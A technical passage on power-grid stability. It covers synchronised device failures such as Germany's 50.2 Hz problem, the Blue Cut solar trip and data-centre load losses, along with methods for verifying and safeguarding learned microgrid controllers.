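The remedy was to vary the settings. Stadtwerke Flensburg's *technische Vorgaben für die SystemStabilitätsVerordnung (SysStabV)* (2012), a local utility's notice to solar owners, explains that the refitted plants switch off at different frequencies. Suppose 14 GW of plants have switch-off points spread evenly between 50.2 and 51.5 Hz. Each rise of 0.1 Hz within that range then disconnects about 1.1 GW, so the frequency can stop rising before the rest switch off. Newer plants instead reduce their output gradually, much as droop control does.

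Most plants needed a software update or a changed setting, but there were about 400,000 systems to fix, and only qualified installers or the manufacturers could do the work. Döring estimated that 8,500 to 11,000 systems could be fixed a month. Even at the higher rate, the work would take 36 months, but the government's order of July 2012 allowed 29. By August 2014, 200,000 systems had been fixed, according to pv magazine (2014), and a German renewable energy agency attributed the delays to the large number of parties involved.

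*Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), by FNN, the German forum that writes technical rules for grids, estimated the cost at €65 million to €175 million. That is about €160 to €440 per system, excluding the administrative costs of manufacturers and grid companies. Electricity customers paid through network charges and a levy. A remote update could have been much faster, but remote access would also let an attacker change every setting at once.

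Varied settings also have smaller, continuing drawbacks. Owners whose plants switch off at a lower grid frequency lose output more often than their neighbours, and inspectors can no longer check every plant against the same setting.

Germany also had a problem with low frequencies. BMWi reports that wind farms, biomass plants, small hydroelectric plants and heat-and-power plants with a combined capacity of 27 GW would switch off if the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz. Even one plant switching off would worsen the grid's shortage, because the grid is already short of power when its frequency is low. About 21,000 plants needed new settings.

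### The Blue Cut fire

California lost about 1,200 MW of solar power on 16 August 2016 because of settings that many inverters shared. The loss occurred when the Blue Cut wildfire caused faults on high-voltage lines east of Los Angeles, fifteen of them that day. The event is described in the *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) from NERC, which writes and enforces reliability standards for the North American grid.

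The worst fault came at 11:45. Protective equipment cleared it in about 40 milliseconds, and no solar plant lost its connection to the grid. Yet plants with a combined output of 1,178 MW stopped supplying power.

About 700 MW of this loss came from inverters that measured a frequency of 57 Hz or lower and tripped within 10 milliseconds. The grid's real frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz. The fault had briefly distorted the voltage wave, and 10 milliseconds is only six-tenths of one cycle, too short to measure the frequency of a distorted wave reliably.

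About another 450 MW was lost because some inverters stayed connected but stopped injecting current when the voltage dropped below their limit, typically 90 percent of nominal. NERC calls this momentary cessation. Such inverters normally start again within a second, but some then raised their output slowly, and full recovery took about two minutes.

Buying inverters from many manufacturers had not protected the grid, because many of them had interpreted the same standard in the same way. According to NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018), the event involved 26 solar plants and ten inverter manufacturers. One of NERC's own standards allowed inverters to trip instantly at 57 Hz, and many manufacturers had read this as a requirement.

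The grid operators then searched their records and found eleven such losses between August 2016 and May 2017, including four on the day of the fire. Solar plants stopped again after ordinary faults in April and May 2018, as NERC's *April and May 2018 Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbances Report* describes.

The manufacturers addressed the false readings with a time delay, so that an inverter trips only if the low frequency persists. The delay has little downside on a large grid, because even if the frequency really were falling by 1 Hz per second, it would take three seconds to drop from 60 to 57 Hz. NERC recommended that inverters which pause at low voltage begin restoring their output within five seconds.

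### Data centres that leave the grid together

Large loads can cause the opposite problem by disconnecting at the same time. On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre load left the grid in the eastern United States after a fault on a single 230 kV line, although no utility equipment had disconnected it. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* traces most of the loss to two automatic schemes, each reasonable on its own.

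The first belonged to the line. Many faults clear within a second, so relays switch a line back on to test whether the fault is gone. This fault was permanent, and repeated attempts by the relays at both ends caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second.

The other scheme was in the data centres' backup systems, which can carry the computers through a dip and return to grid power straight afterwards. But some also count dips, and after three within a minute they typically switch to backup power until somebody reconnects them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand disconnected from the grid together and stayed off for hours.

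Spacing the attempts more than 30 seconds apart would have prevented three dips within a minute, but customers on a line with a temporary fault would wait longer for their power. NERC advises grid companies to consider these load losses when they set their relays.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of thirteen eastern and midwestern states, says that a 230 kV line in northern Virginia failed mechanically and protective equipment correctly disconnected it. Data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup generators. With less power flowing, the voltage rose, which caused another 1,099 MW of load to disconnect. PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 MW, less than the two drops combined, perhaps because some load returned in between.

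The second wave resembles the blackout in Spain and Portugal, where each disconnection raised the voltage at the plants still connected. Here the operators had enough margin, and they cut generation, used other equipment to lower the voltage, and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, called the data centres "too sensitive to the kind of voltage that they like".

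A data centre that switches to its own generators affects the grid in the same way as a microgrid that islands. Each owner was right to protect its site, and none lost its computers, but together they left the grid with a sudden surplus of power. To create the same surplus, 19,000 microgrids with a load of 200 kW each would have to island at once. The United States has more than 5,000 microgrids of all sizes, spread across the country, so microgrids alone are not yet much of a danger. Home batteries that all switch to backup power at the same voltage could become one sooner, since 760,000 homes using 5 kW each would be enough.

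NERC had issued an alert eleven weeks earlier, on 4 May 2026, at the most serious of its three levels. The alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven actions for grid companies. They include collecting each data centre's protection settings, representing them in planning models, installing fault recorders and, where possible, testing sites at voltages 10 percent above and below nominal. Grid companies had to reply by 3 August, but the alert did not require them to carry out the actions.

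The models matter because, according to NERC (2026), existing planning studies did not predict the load losses. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) adds that such losses and oscillations develop within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond. PJM (2026) proposed new connection requirements for data centres in September. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM both sent proposals to the federal regulator in November.

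### Cheap hours and random delays

Prices can synchronise devices as effectively as a fault can. Suppose 500 electric cars share a substation, each needs two hours of charging at 7 kW, and electricity is cheap from midnight to six. If every charger starts at midnight, the cars draw 3.5 MW until two o'clock and then nothing. Spreading the same charging evenly over the six hours would require only 1.17 MW. The low price was meant to move demand away from the evening peak, but it creates a new peak three times as high as necessary.

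Power stations show a milder version of this every day. In continental Europe many of them follow trading schedules that change on the hour, while demand changes smoothly, so the grid's frequency tends to jump or dip around the hour.

A random delay keeps the chargers from all starting at once. Since 2022, Britain has required new home chargers to have a delay of up to ten minutes. In the example, the load then climbs to 3.5 MW over ten minutes, which gives other power stations time to respond. But the load still reaches 3.5 MW, because the cars charge for much longer than the delay.

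Lowering the peak requires a longer delay. If each charger picks a random starting time in the first four hours, about half the cars are charging at the busiest time and the peak falls to around 1.75 MW. The average car starts two hours later, and a driver who needs the car at two in the morning may find it uncharged. A controller that schedules charging around each driver's departure time could do better, but it would need data that a random delay doesn't.

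Random delays are harmful when the grid needs a fast response. Suppose a fleet of home batteries can supply 10 MW, and each battery waits a random time of up to ten minutes before responding. Ten seconds after a power station fails, the fleet is supplying only about 170 kW. An islanded microgrid's frequency can fall by 1 Hz in less than half a second, so random delays suit charging schedules but not droop control.

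Delays also help at the end of an outage, when thousands of heaters, chargers and batteries would otherwise switch on together. NERC noted that the data centres' return caused no trouble in 2024, but that reconnecting that much load without a controlled ramp could have. The drawback of delays is that some customers wait longer than others.

### Six inverters on one line

Devices can also destabilise one another by correcting the same error. Suppose several inverters at the end of one line each measure the voltage there and adjust their reactive power to bring the voltage back to nominal. In normalised units, where the nominal voltage is 1, the line's reactance is 0.05 and each inverter has a gain of 4, so it absorbs 0.04 units of reactive power for each 1 percent of excess voltage.

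If one inverter sees a voltage 5 percent too high, it absorbs 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 units. That lowers the voltage by 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1 percent. With n inverters the correction is n times as large. If they all update at the same moment, the error follows

e(next) = d − n · 4 · 0.05 · e(now)

where d is the error the line would have with no correction at all. The factor n × 4 × 0.05, or 0.2n, decides what happens. Below 1, each swing is smaller than the one before. Above 1, each is larger.

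| Update | 1 inverter | 5 inverters | 6 inverters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 4.0% | 0.0% | −1.0% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 4.2% | 0.0% | −2.4% |
| 4 | 4.2% | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 4.2% | 0.0% | −4.5% |
| 6 | 4.2% | 5.0% | 10.4% |

One inverter settles quickly and would pass a laboratory test with a wide margin. Five inverters swing between 0 and 5 percent indefinitely. With six, each swing is larger than the last, so the household that installs the sixth destabilises the line even though its inverter is identical to the others.

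Real inverters can't follow the last column for long, because each has a limit on its reactive power. If that limit is 0.1 units, the six inverters end up alternating between 2.0 and 2.6 percent. Such a small oscillation might cause little more than flickering lights, but a higher limit allows a larger oscillation, which could make other equipment trip.

Farivar, Chen and Low (2013), in *Equilibrium and dynamics of local voltage control in distribution systems*, proved that local voltage controllers of this type have exactly one set of voltages at which they can all come to rest. Zhou, Farivar and colleagues (2018), in *Reverse and Forward Engineering of Local Voltage Control in Distribution Networks*, give a general condition under which simultaneous updates reach it:

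σ_max(A · X) < 1

A is a diagonal matrix of each inverter's steepest gain. The entry of X for inverters i and j is the reactance of the lines that their paths to the substation share. σ_max, the largest singular value, is the most one round of corrections can magnify an error. For n identical inverters behind one line, every entry of X is 0.05 and σ_max is 0.2n, as in the example.

Location affects whether the inverters meet this condition. If the six inverters are split into two groups of three on separate lines from the substation, the groups share no reactance, and each group has a factor of 0.6 and settles. An engineer can do a simpler but stricter check by hand, multiplying the steepest gain by the largest row total of X. Passing either check guarantees stability in a simplified linear model of the network, but failing one does not always mean that the real network will oscillate.

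Lowering the gain can make the inverters stable, but it leaves a larger voltage error. With a gain of 2, six inverters have a factor of 0.6 and settle at an error of 3.1 percent. With a gain of 4, the error would be 2.3 percent if they could settle. Zhou and colleagues describe this trade-off as a basic limitation of such controls, since steeper responses hold the voltage better but are less stable.

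Damping avoids that trade-off. Each inverter moves only part of the way, by a fraction γ, from its present reactive power to the amount that the rule demands:

q(next) = (1 − γ) · q(now) − γ · 4 · e(now)

With γ at 0.5, the error for six inverters goes from 5 percent to 2.0, then 2.3, and settles at 2.27. Zhou and colleagues prove that the method works if γ is below 2 / (1 + λ), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of A · X, again 0.2n in the example. For six inverters, γ must be below 0.91. With γ at 0.5, the limit is reached at fifteen inverters, so damping lets more inverters share a line, but not an unlimited number. Damping also slows the response when only one inverter is present.

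Updating at different times also helps. If the six inverters act one after another, each measures the voltage after the previous one has acted. The error falls to 1.3 percent after the first round, rises to 2.3 percent after the second, and stays close to that. Random timing can approximate this without communication, although some inverters will still act at the same time by chance.

Zhou and colleagues tested their results on a simulation of a feeder with five solar plants, owned by the utility Southern California Edison. With undamped updates, the voltage failed to settle once the gain rose above 26. Damping the updates made it settle at a gain of 27. The undamped limit is higher than in the six-inverter example partly because this feeder's reactances are much smaller.

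Higher demand can also make a network unstable, even when no inverters are added. In *A Local Control Approach to Voltage Regulation in Distribution Networks*, Zhang, Domínguez-García and Tse (2013) disturbed the voltages on a simulated 34-bus feeder by up to 10 percent. Their local controllers restored the voltages at normal demand but failed when demand was about three times as high, so a test at normal demand alone would not have revealed the problem.

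### When every controller learns at once

All the controllers described in this section followed fixed rules. The solar and data-centre losses were actual events, the risk from the German cutoff was calculated, and the oscillating feeders were simulated. No publicly documented power failure seems to have come from controllers learning alongside one another, which is unsurprising given how few are in service.

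As a simple example, suppose 100 home batteries can each charge in an early or a late hour, and the price in each hour rises with the number charging. Each battery's controller picks the hour that was cheaper the day before. If 60 charge early and 40 late on the first day, the late hour is cheaper, so all 100 choose it on the second day. On the third day all 100 choose the early hour, and they keep alternating. Each controller has correct data about the previous day, but the hour that was cheaper then becomes the more expensive one because the other 99 controllers choose it too.

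Researchers call a shared grid non-stationary because the behaviour of its controllers can change over time. The data a controller collected last month may no longer describe how its neighbours behave. Ding and Pournaras contrast this with federated training, where one site's update does not change what the other sites measure.

Slower learning damps the swings, much as γ did for the inverters. If only 10 percent of the batteries in the more expensive hour switch each day, the number in each hour eventually moves between about 47 and 53. But the batteries also respond slowly to real changes. If the late hour became permanently cheaper, about half the batteries in the early hour would still be there after six days.

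Rewarding each controller only for its own owner's savings can leave the group worse off, even after the controllers have settled on what to do. Suppose ten batteries share a transformer that can supply five at a time. Charging in the cheap hour saves an owner $1. Each battery beyond the fifth does $3 of damage to the transformer, and the ten owners split the bill equally. The sixth owner to charge saves $1 and pays 30 cents towards the extra damage, so charging is worthwhile, and the same is true for the other four. All ten therefore charge, which saves them $10 in total but causes $15 of damage. The group loses $5, whereas it would have gained $5 if only five had charged.

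One solution is to reward each controller for the difference it makes to the group's total. The sixth battery would then receive 1 − 3 = −$2 for charging and would learn to wait. But Ding and Pournaras note that an agent with only local data cannot calculate this difference, whereas a central trainer can, by comparing the actual result with what would have happened if that agent had acted differently.

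Traffic lights illustrate how controllers that work alone can fail together. A controller that clears its own junction's queue as fast as possible may send too many cars to the next junction. It may also learn to overreact to congestion that neighbouring junctions caused. Sometimes the network recovers fastest if one junction keeps a longer queue for a while. Similarly, a microgrid might have to hold back its battery power so that a neighbour can restart.

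A few energy experiments, all simulated, hint at such conflicts. In the typhoon study by Wu and colleagues, load shedding fell slightly when three of the five learned controllers failed. The controllers may have been interfering with one another, but the charge left in the failed batteries could explain the result just as well. Kandukuri and colleagues' controllers eliminated voltage violations but made the phases less balanced.

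In both experiments, the controllers trained together in a simulator and then stopped learning, so neither really tests simultaneous learning in use. A proper test would let several controllers with separate rewards keep learning on one network for months, and compare them with the same controllers when they stop learning after training. It would also have to add new controllers along the way, because people buy batteries at different times.

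### Identical training, identical mistakes

Training one controller by itself and installing many copies can recreate the six-inverter problem. Suppose a learned voltage controller trains alone on the line in that example, and its reward depends only on how close the voltage stays to nominal. A gain of 15 leaves an error of 2.9 percent, while a gain of 4 leaves 4.2 percent. The voltage still settles at the higher gain, because the factor is 15 × 0.05 = 0.75. Training would therefore favour the higher gain, but two copies on the same line would have a factor of 1.5 and oscillate.

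Training each controller alongside the right number of neighbours should prevent this failure, but that number changes after installation. A neural network's gain may also vary with voltage, and the stability condition must use the largest value. Finding that value is part of proving a learned controller stable.

Controllers that are copies of one another also make the same mistakes at the same time. Suppose 100 microgrids each have a learned controller that mishandles 1 percent of storms. If their errors are independent, an average of one microgrid fails per storm, and the chance that ten or more fail in the same storm is less than one in ten million. If all 100 run the same neural network and face the same conditions, they all fail in 1 percent of storms and none fails in the rest. The average number of failures is the same, but a region can send repair crews and mobile generators to one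 failed microgrid far more easily than to 100.

A microgrid owner who looks only at the average failure rate would see no difference between these cases. The difference should matter a great deal to a regional operator, who could ask for controllers trained on different data or by different methods, or ask some sites to keep conventional rules. Each variant then needs its own tests, and some sites will run a controller that performs worse than the best one available.

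Using controllers from different companies may not be enough to prevent shared failures. In the Blue Cut event, inverters from ten manufacturers misread the grid in the same way. Learned controllers from different companies could also share a weakness if they trained in the same public simulator, for example one in which islanding always succeeds.

### Conflicting applications in mobile networks

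Mobile phone networks face a related problem because operators can now run control applications from different suppliers on the same network under Open RAN, a set of specifications for mixing suppliers' equipment. Some of these applications use machine learning.

Suppose one application in a mobile network saves energy by switching off lightly used cells at night, and another spreads the load by moving phones from busy cells to lightly used ones. The second may fill a cell that the first was about to switch off. Or the first may switch the cell off, crowding its phones into neighbouring cells, and the second then starts moving them again. Each application works well alone, so a supplier testing only its own would not find the problem.

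The O-RAN Alliance, the industry group behind the specifications, classifies conflicts by how easy they are to detect. In a direct conflict, two applications set the same parameter to different values, and software can catch this by comparing their commands. In an indirect conflict, applications set different parameters that affect the same thing. For example, tilting an antenna and changing the signal strength at which phones switch cells both move the edge of a cell's coverage. In an implicit conflict, the connection is even harder to see, and operators may notice only that performance has dropped. Most published studies of these conflicts use simulations or laboratory networks, so they provide little evidence of how often the conflicts disrupt service for real customers.

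Microgrids can have the same conflicts. Suppose one application uses a 2 MWh battery to trade electricity and another uses it to prepare for outages. At six in the evening, when the price is high, the trading application would sell 1.5 MWh, but the backup application would keep 1.6 MWh, enough to supply a 200 kW load for eight hours. If both can command the battery, it may discharge and recharge repeatedly, which wears it out and loses energy.

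This conflict is direct, so a fixed priority can settle it. If the backup application has priority, the trading application can sell only 0.4 MWh, and the owner gives up the income from the other 1.1 MWh every evening, even though the main grid rarely fails. An indirect conflict is harder to settle this way. A heating application that shifts demand to the early morning never sends the battery a command, but it can leave the battery too empty for an outage at dawn.

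## Verifying controllers that keep adapting

A laboratory test of one inverter would not have revealed that six identical ones on the same line oscillate, and neither would the conformity tests that manufacturers have to pass. An operator who wants to rely on a learned controller needs evidence about the controller and the grid together. From any normal starting condition, and for any disturbance on a stated list, frequency and voltage should stay within their limits:

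if x(0) ∈ X₀ and w ∈ W, then x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ 0

Here x is the state of the grid and its controllers, X₀ is the set of starting conditions, w is the disturbance, W is the stated list of disturbances, and S is the set of states within limits. A proof covers only the disturbances in W, so one that includes a 10 kW pump starting does not cover a 50 kW pump.

Utilities mostly check this by simulation. An operator picks a handful of events, simulates each one and checks whether frequency and voltage stay within limits, as Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026) describe in *Power System CBFs*. This leaves all other events untested. Staying within limits is a stronger requirement than stability, which only means that the grid settles after a disturbance. If the frequency in continental Europe dips to 48.8 Hz and then returns to 50 Hz, the grid is stable, but load shedding will have started at 49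 Hz.

### Bounding a neural network's outputs

A neural network is a long formula, so a computer can bound its outputs over a whole range of inputs without trying them one by one. Take a battery controller with only two neurons, where x is the fall in frequency in tenths of a hertz and u is the battery's output in megawatts:

u = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

The output rises to 1 MW as the frequency falls by 0.1 Hz, then stays there. For falls of up to 0.2 Hz, the first neuron gives between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so a quick bound on the output is −1 to 2 MW. This bound is correct but useless, because it doesn't rule out −1 MW, which would mean charging the battery during a shortage.

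Splitting the problem into cases gives a better bound. When the second neuron is off, x is at most 1 and u equals x. When it is on, u = x − (x − 1) = 1. The output therefore stays between 0 and 1 MW. But every neuron that can be either on or off doubles the number of cases. Solvers can rule out many cases at once, though the work still grows quickly with the size of the network.

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, brought this method to power systems. Their networks labelled operating points of a grid as safe or unsafe, but did not control anything. For the largest grid, which had 162 buses and a neural network of 400 neurons, the solver had no answer after 50 minutes. The researchers then retrained the network with 80 percent of its weights set to zero, which did not reduce its accuracy on test data, and the solver finished in 22 seconds.

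It proved that the network labels every point unsafe until at least one generator or wind farm reaches 65.2 percent of its range. In the grid model, the first safe point is at 66.2 percent, so the network labels at least one unsafe point as safe. The network's accuracy of more than 99 percent on test data did not show where that error was.

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, extended the approach to a grid of 793 buses, using networks that choose economical generator settings. They included the bounds in the training, which penalised the worst case over all permitted loads as well as errors on individual examples. In 5,000 test cases, the largest voltage violation was 0.05 of nominal. The proved bound was 0.35, so the true worst case is somewhere between the two. Without the worst-case penalty, the bound was 53 times the nominal voltage,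 which probably reflects a loose calculation more than any real danger. They accept that even 0.35 may be too high for widespread use.

These results apply to fixed settings, not to the seconds in which a grid moves from one setting to another. Bounded outputs don't guarantee stability either, because six inverters can oscillate while each stays within its limits.

### An energy that can only fall

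A marble in a bowl loses energy to friction until it rests at the bottom, and nobody needs to calculate its path to know that. Engineers prove that a grid settles in a similar way, by finding a quantity that keeps falling until the grid is at rest. They call it a Lyapunov function. For a single machine with a battery that responds to frequency,

M · dω/dt = −D · ω − u(ω)

where ω is the deviation from normal frequency, M the inertia, D the damping and u the amount by which the battery cuts its output. Choose V = ½ · M · ω² as the energy. Then

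dV/dt = −D · ω² − ω · u(ω)

If the battery cuts its output when the frequency is high and raises it when the frequency is low, both terms reduce V. With D = 1 and ω = 0.2, a correct response of 0.5 gives dV/dt = −0.04 − 0.10 = −0.14. The same response in the wrong direction gives −0.04 + 0.10 = 0.06, so V grows and the frequency moves further from normal.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020) extended this argument to grids with many machines by adding the energy that depends on the angles between them. They proved that the grid settles if every controller's response is zero at normal frequency and rises with the deviation. Droop control follows this rule with a straight line. A neural network can learn any rising curve, such as one that is gentle near normal frequency and steep further away. Cui and colleagues built their network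 from pieces whose combined slope cannot be negative, so training cannot produce a controller that breaks the rule.

They tested it on a simulated grid with 39 buses and ten generators, alongside a neural network with no such restriction. The unrestricted network's training loss levelled off, suggesting that the network had learned the task, but the grid's frequency oscillated widely in the test. Training had covered a limited number of runs, each two seconds long.

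The proof assumes that lines lose no power, that voltage stays at nominal, that the angle between connected buses stays below 90 degrees, and that controllers respond instantly. These assumptions suit a transmission grid better than a microgrid, whose low-voltage cables have more resistance and whose voltage varies more. Delays matter too, since the six inverters that oscillated also followed a rule that rose steadily from zero. The proof also does not guarantee that the frequency stays within its limits as it returns to normal.

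More recent work applies the method to microgrids. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) describes a neural network trained to copy an optimal controller, with Lyapunov conditions built into the training. In a simulated 33-node microgrid with diesel and wind power, wind turbines used the network to keep the frequency within set limits during several disturbances.

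### Combining local guarantees

Proving that a whole grid is stable requires data about every device, which owners may not want to share. An alternative is to set a condition that each device can meet on its own, chosen so that any network of devices that meet it is stable.

The small-gain condition uses each part's gain, the largest ratio between the size of its output and the size of its input. If two parts in a loop have gains of 0.5 and 1.2, the product is 0.6, so a disturbance shrinks to at most 0.6 of its size each time round the loop. Its total effect is at most 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times the original disturbance. If the product is 1 or more, the loop may still be stable, but the condition can't prove it.

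A passive device never gives out more energy than it has taken in, so it cannot feed an oscillation. Engineers usually apply this condition to small deviations around normal operation, so a battery can be passive while it supplies power. A loop is stable if one part is passive and the other strictly passive, according to *Decentralized Stability Certificates for Interoperability in Power-Electronics-Dominated Power Systems* (2026).

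Inverters with delayed controls often fail the passivity test at some frequencies, and researchers have found several ways around this. The same article describes a looser test in which the loop must meet either a gain condition or a phase condition at each frequency. *Decentralized Stability Certificates in IBR-Dominated Grids* (2026) uses loop transformations, which rewrite the equations to compensate for a lack of passivity. *Decentralized Parametric Stability Certificates for Grid-Forming Converter Control* (2025) turns passivity conditions into tuning rules that an engineer can apply to one grid-forming inverter at a time, and uses a nine-bus grid as an example. For direct-current microgrids, *Decentralized Certification of Regional Pole Placement via Positive Functions* (2026) derives a condition on the network and a test that each unit can pass without communicating or revealing its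 model.

Saccani, Massai and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Distributed Performance Boosting through Neural Control for Plug-and-Play Networks*, applied the small-gain idea to learned controllers. Their neural networks add a correction to conventional controllers that already keep the microgrid stable. Each network receives only the part of the measurements that a built-in model failed to predict. If the model were perfect, this part would not depend on the networks' own actions, so there would be no new feedback loop to destabilise. With an imperfect model, the microgrid stays stable if

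γ_Δ · (γ_F + 1) · γ_R < 1

where γ_Δ measures the model's error, γ_F how strongly the microgrid responds to a command, and γ_R the gain of all the neural networks together. In their simulated microgrid, the first two were 0.000022 and 14.26. With γ_R at 25, the product is about 0.008, far below 1.

Saccani and colleagues built the networks so that γ_R stays within its limit for any parameter values, so the guarantee holds at every step of training. In the simulation, one of six units joined the microgrid, the load rose, and another unit left. The neural networks reduced the peak voltage deviation after these events by 56 to 60 percent compared with the conventional controllers alone. The error estimates hold only while every voltage is within 10 volts of its target. The team checked this condition for the simulated runs but did not prove that it always holds.

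| Method | What it proves | Main assumptions | Largest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding outputs | outputs stay within a bound for every input in a set | fixed parameters, grid at rest | 793 buses (Giraud and colleagues) |
| Lyapunov function | the grid settles after a disturbance | no line losses, constant voltage, instant response | 39 buses (Cui and colleagues) |
| Small-gain condition | the network stays stable as the controllers train | stable conventional controllers, a good model | six units (Saccani and colleagues) |

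All three examples are simulations. The figures in the last column are not directly comparable, because the 793-bus result does not cover how the grid's state changes over time.

### How adaptation undoes a proof

Retraining changes a neural network's parameters, so the output bounds that Giraud and colleagues proved would not apply to the retrained network, even if only one weight had changed. The proofs by Cui and by Saccani still hold after retraining because they cover every set of parameters that the network's design allows.

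Neighbours are harder to control. The Lyapunov proof requires a rising response at every controller, so an update to one neighbour's battery can invalidate the guarantee for a microgrid that hasn't changed. A proof that treats the neighbours as part of a fixed grid fails as soon as one of them learns a different response, adds a second battery or disconnects.

Switching changes the network itself. A microgrid with 20 independent switches has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible configurations. Even if only one in a hundred is usable, more than 10,000 remain. Formal proof also takes much longer for larger systems. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) therefore proves its results only for small systems and checks medium ones by sampling. It argues that success on enough samples makes the guarantee for medium systems "almost assured", which is weaker than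 a proof.

Proofs that cover many configurations avoid this problem. The result by Cui and colleagues holds for any arrangement of the lines, as long as the grid can carry the power. The method by Saccani and colleagues can use one worst-case limit for a whole family of networks, or recalculate the limits locally after each change. When the sixth unit joined their microgrid, only that unit and its two new neighbours needed new limits.

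Both options reduce what the controllers can do. In a simplified version of their design, where γ_R is 1 and the busiest unit has d neighbours, the largest gain that all units can have is

1 / √(d · (d + 1))

The permitted gain is 0.29 for three neighbours and 0.18 for five, so preparing for five when there are only three would give up more than a third of it.

Even if a microgrid is stable in every configuration, switching between configurations may make it unstable. Suppose a disturbance loses 20 percent of its energy between switches, but each switch adds 30 percent. The energy then grows by a factor of 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 with each switch. Waiting until the disturbance has lost 40 percent of its energy changes the factor to 0.6 × 1.3 = 0.78, so a minimum time between switches can restore stability.

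### Thirty thousand trials without a failure

Testing needs no model of the neural network, but it needs a great many trials. If a controller fails with probability p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, that chance has to be no more than 5 percent at p = 0.0001:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 29,956

A single failure along the way raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials.

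Microgrids rarely produce that much evidence in the field. The Redwood Coast Airport Microgrid islanded 63 times in 38 months, so it would take about 1,500 years to reach 30,000 events. Even 63 successes without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below 4.6 percent. A thousand similar microgrids could reach 30,000 events in 18 months, but events caused by the same storm would not be independent trials.

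Simulation is faster than hardware-in-the-loop testing, which runs in real time but includes the physical controller's delays and rounding errors. At ten seconds each, 30,000 hardware runs take three and a half days. Several test beds can share the work, but they all use the same grid model, so extra runs don't correct its mistakes.

An update can make this evidence obsolete. If a manufacturer retrained its controller every week, repeating the trials would occupy one test bed for half of each week. Engineers can rerun old cases to check whether an update has broken something that used to work. But if they keep adjusting the controller until it passes the same 30,000 cases, passing them no longer shows how it would handle new ones.

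The number of possible configurations makes testing even harder. One ten-second run in each of the 1,048,576 configurations would take 121 days. Choosing configurations at random for the 30,000 trials would give a fair estimate of the average failure rate but would miss at least 97 percent of the configurations, perhaps including the one that matters after a particular line breaks.

Testing is therefore good at finding common faults but poor at showing that rare ones are absent. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be acceptable for a controller that schedules a battery, and checking for that rate takes only about 3,000 trials. A controller that holds an island's frequency acts many times a second, so it probably needs a proof, or a safeguard that works whatever the controller does.

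### Limits that hold whatever the controller learns

The simplest safeguard restricts what a learned controller can command. In the two-inverter island from earlier, droop control splits a 90 kW load into 60 and 30 kW at 49.9 Hz. If a learned controller can shift each droop line by at most 0.1 Hz up or down, then even with its worst choices the frequency settles between 49.8 and 50 Hz, and the small inverter carries between 23 and 37 kW, well within its 50 kW rating.

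An engineer can calculate these limits without knowing anything about the neural network, but they apply only once the island has settled. A controller that jumped between +0.1 and −0.1 Hz several times a second could still cause oscillations, so the shift's rate of change also needs a limit.

Fixed limits have to be cautious enough for the worst moment, which wastes capacity the rest of the time. A safety filter adjusts to the situation. It passes the learned controller's command through unless the command would be unsafe, and then makes the smallest change that is enough, as Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*. One possible rule for keeping the frequency f above 49.5 Hz is

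df/dt ≥ −2 · (f − 49.5)

The frequency is allowed to fall by up to 0.8 Hz per second at 49.9 Hz, by up to 0.2 Hz per second at 49.6 Hz, and not at all at the limit.

In the small microgrid whose engine stores 100 kilojoules, each kilowatt of shortage lowers the frequency by about 0.25 Hz per second. At 49.6 Hz, the rule allows a shortage of 0.8 kW. If the load exceeds the engine's output by 8 kW and the learned controller commands only 5 kW from the battery, the filter raises the command to 7.2 kW. But if the battery can deliver at most 6 kW, no command satisfies the rule, and the frequency reaches 49.5 Hz about 0.2 seconds later. The operator then needs another defence, such as load shedding.

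The tests by Albustami and colleagues show the same limitation. When load rose by 5 percent in 0.2 seconds on a simulated grid with four generators, the voltage left its permitted range unless the filter was active. After a generator tripped, the filter reduced the drop in frequency but could not keep the frequency within limits. On a 39-bus grid, the filter reduced the worst voltage violation by a factor of 5.6 during one rise in load. During a larger rise, it prevented a collapse but did not keep every voltage in range. The study's formal proofs cover milder events, in which load rises by 2 percent.

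A filter also has to finish its calculation in time. Theirs took less than the 20-millisecond simulation step on average, and most of that time went into preparing the equations. Mestres and colleagues derived a direct formula that can replace the optimisation inside such filters, which helps in devices that act very often.

### One override, step by step

Instead of correcting a command, a safeguard can take control away from the neural network altogether. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, tested this with a neural network that regulates the voltage of a solar inverter and has droop control as its backup. The design depends on a barrier certificate, a function h of the microgrid's state. If h is positive, droop control can keep the voltage within limits from that state onwards. Every 3.2 milliseconds,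 the following happens:

1. The neural network receives the measurements and proposes a command.
2. A separate decision module predicts what h will be 3.2 milliseconds later if the inverter carries out the command, and subtracts the largest possible error in the prediction.
3. If the result is zero or less, or if the state could leave the range in which the prediction is valid, the module rejects the command and droop control takes over.
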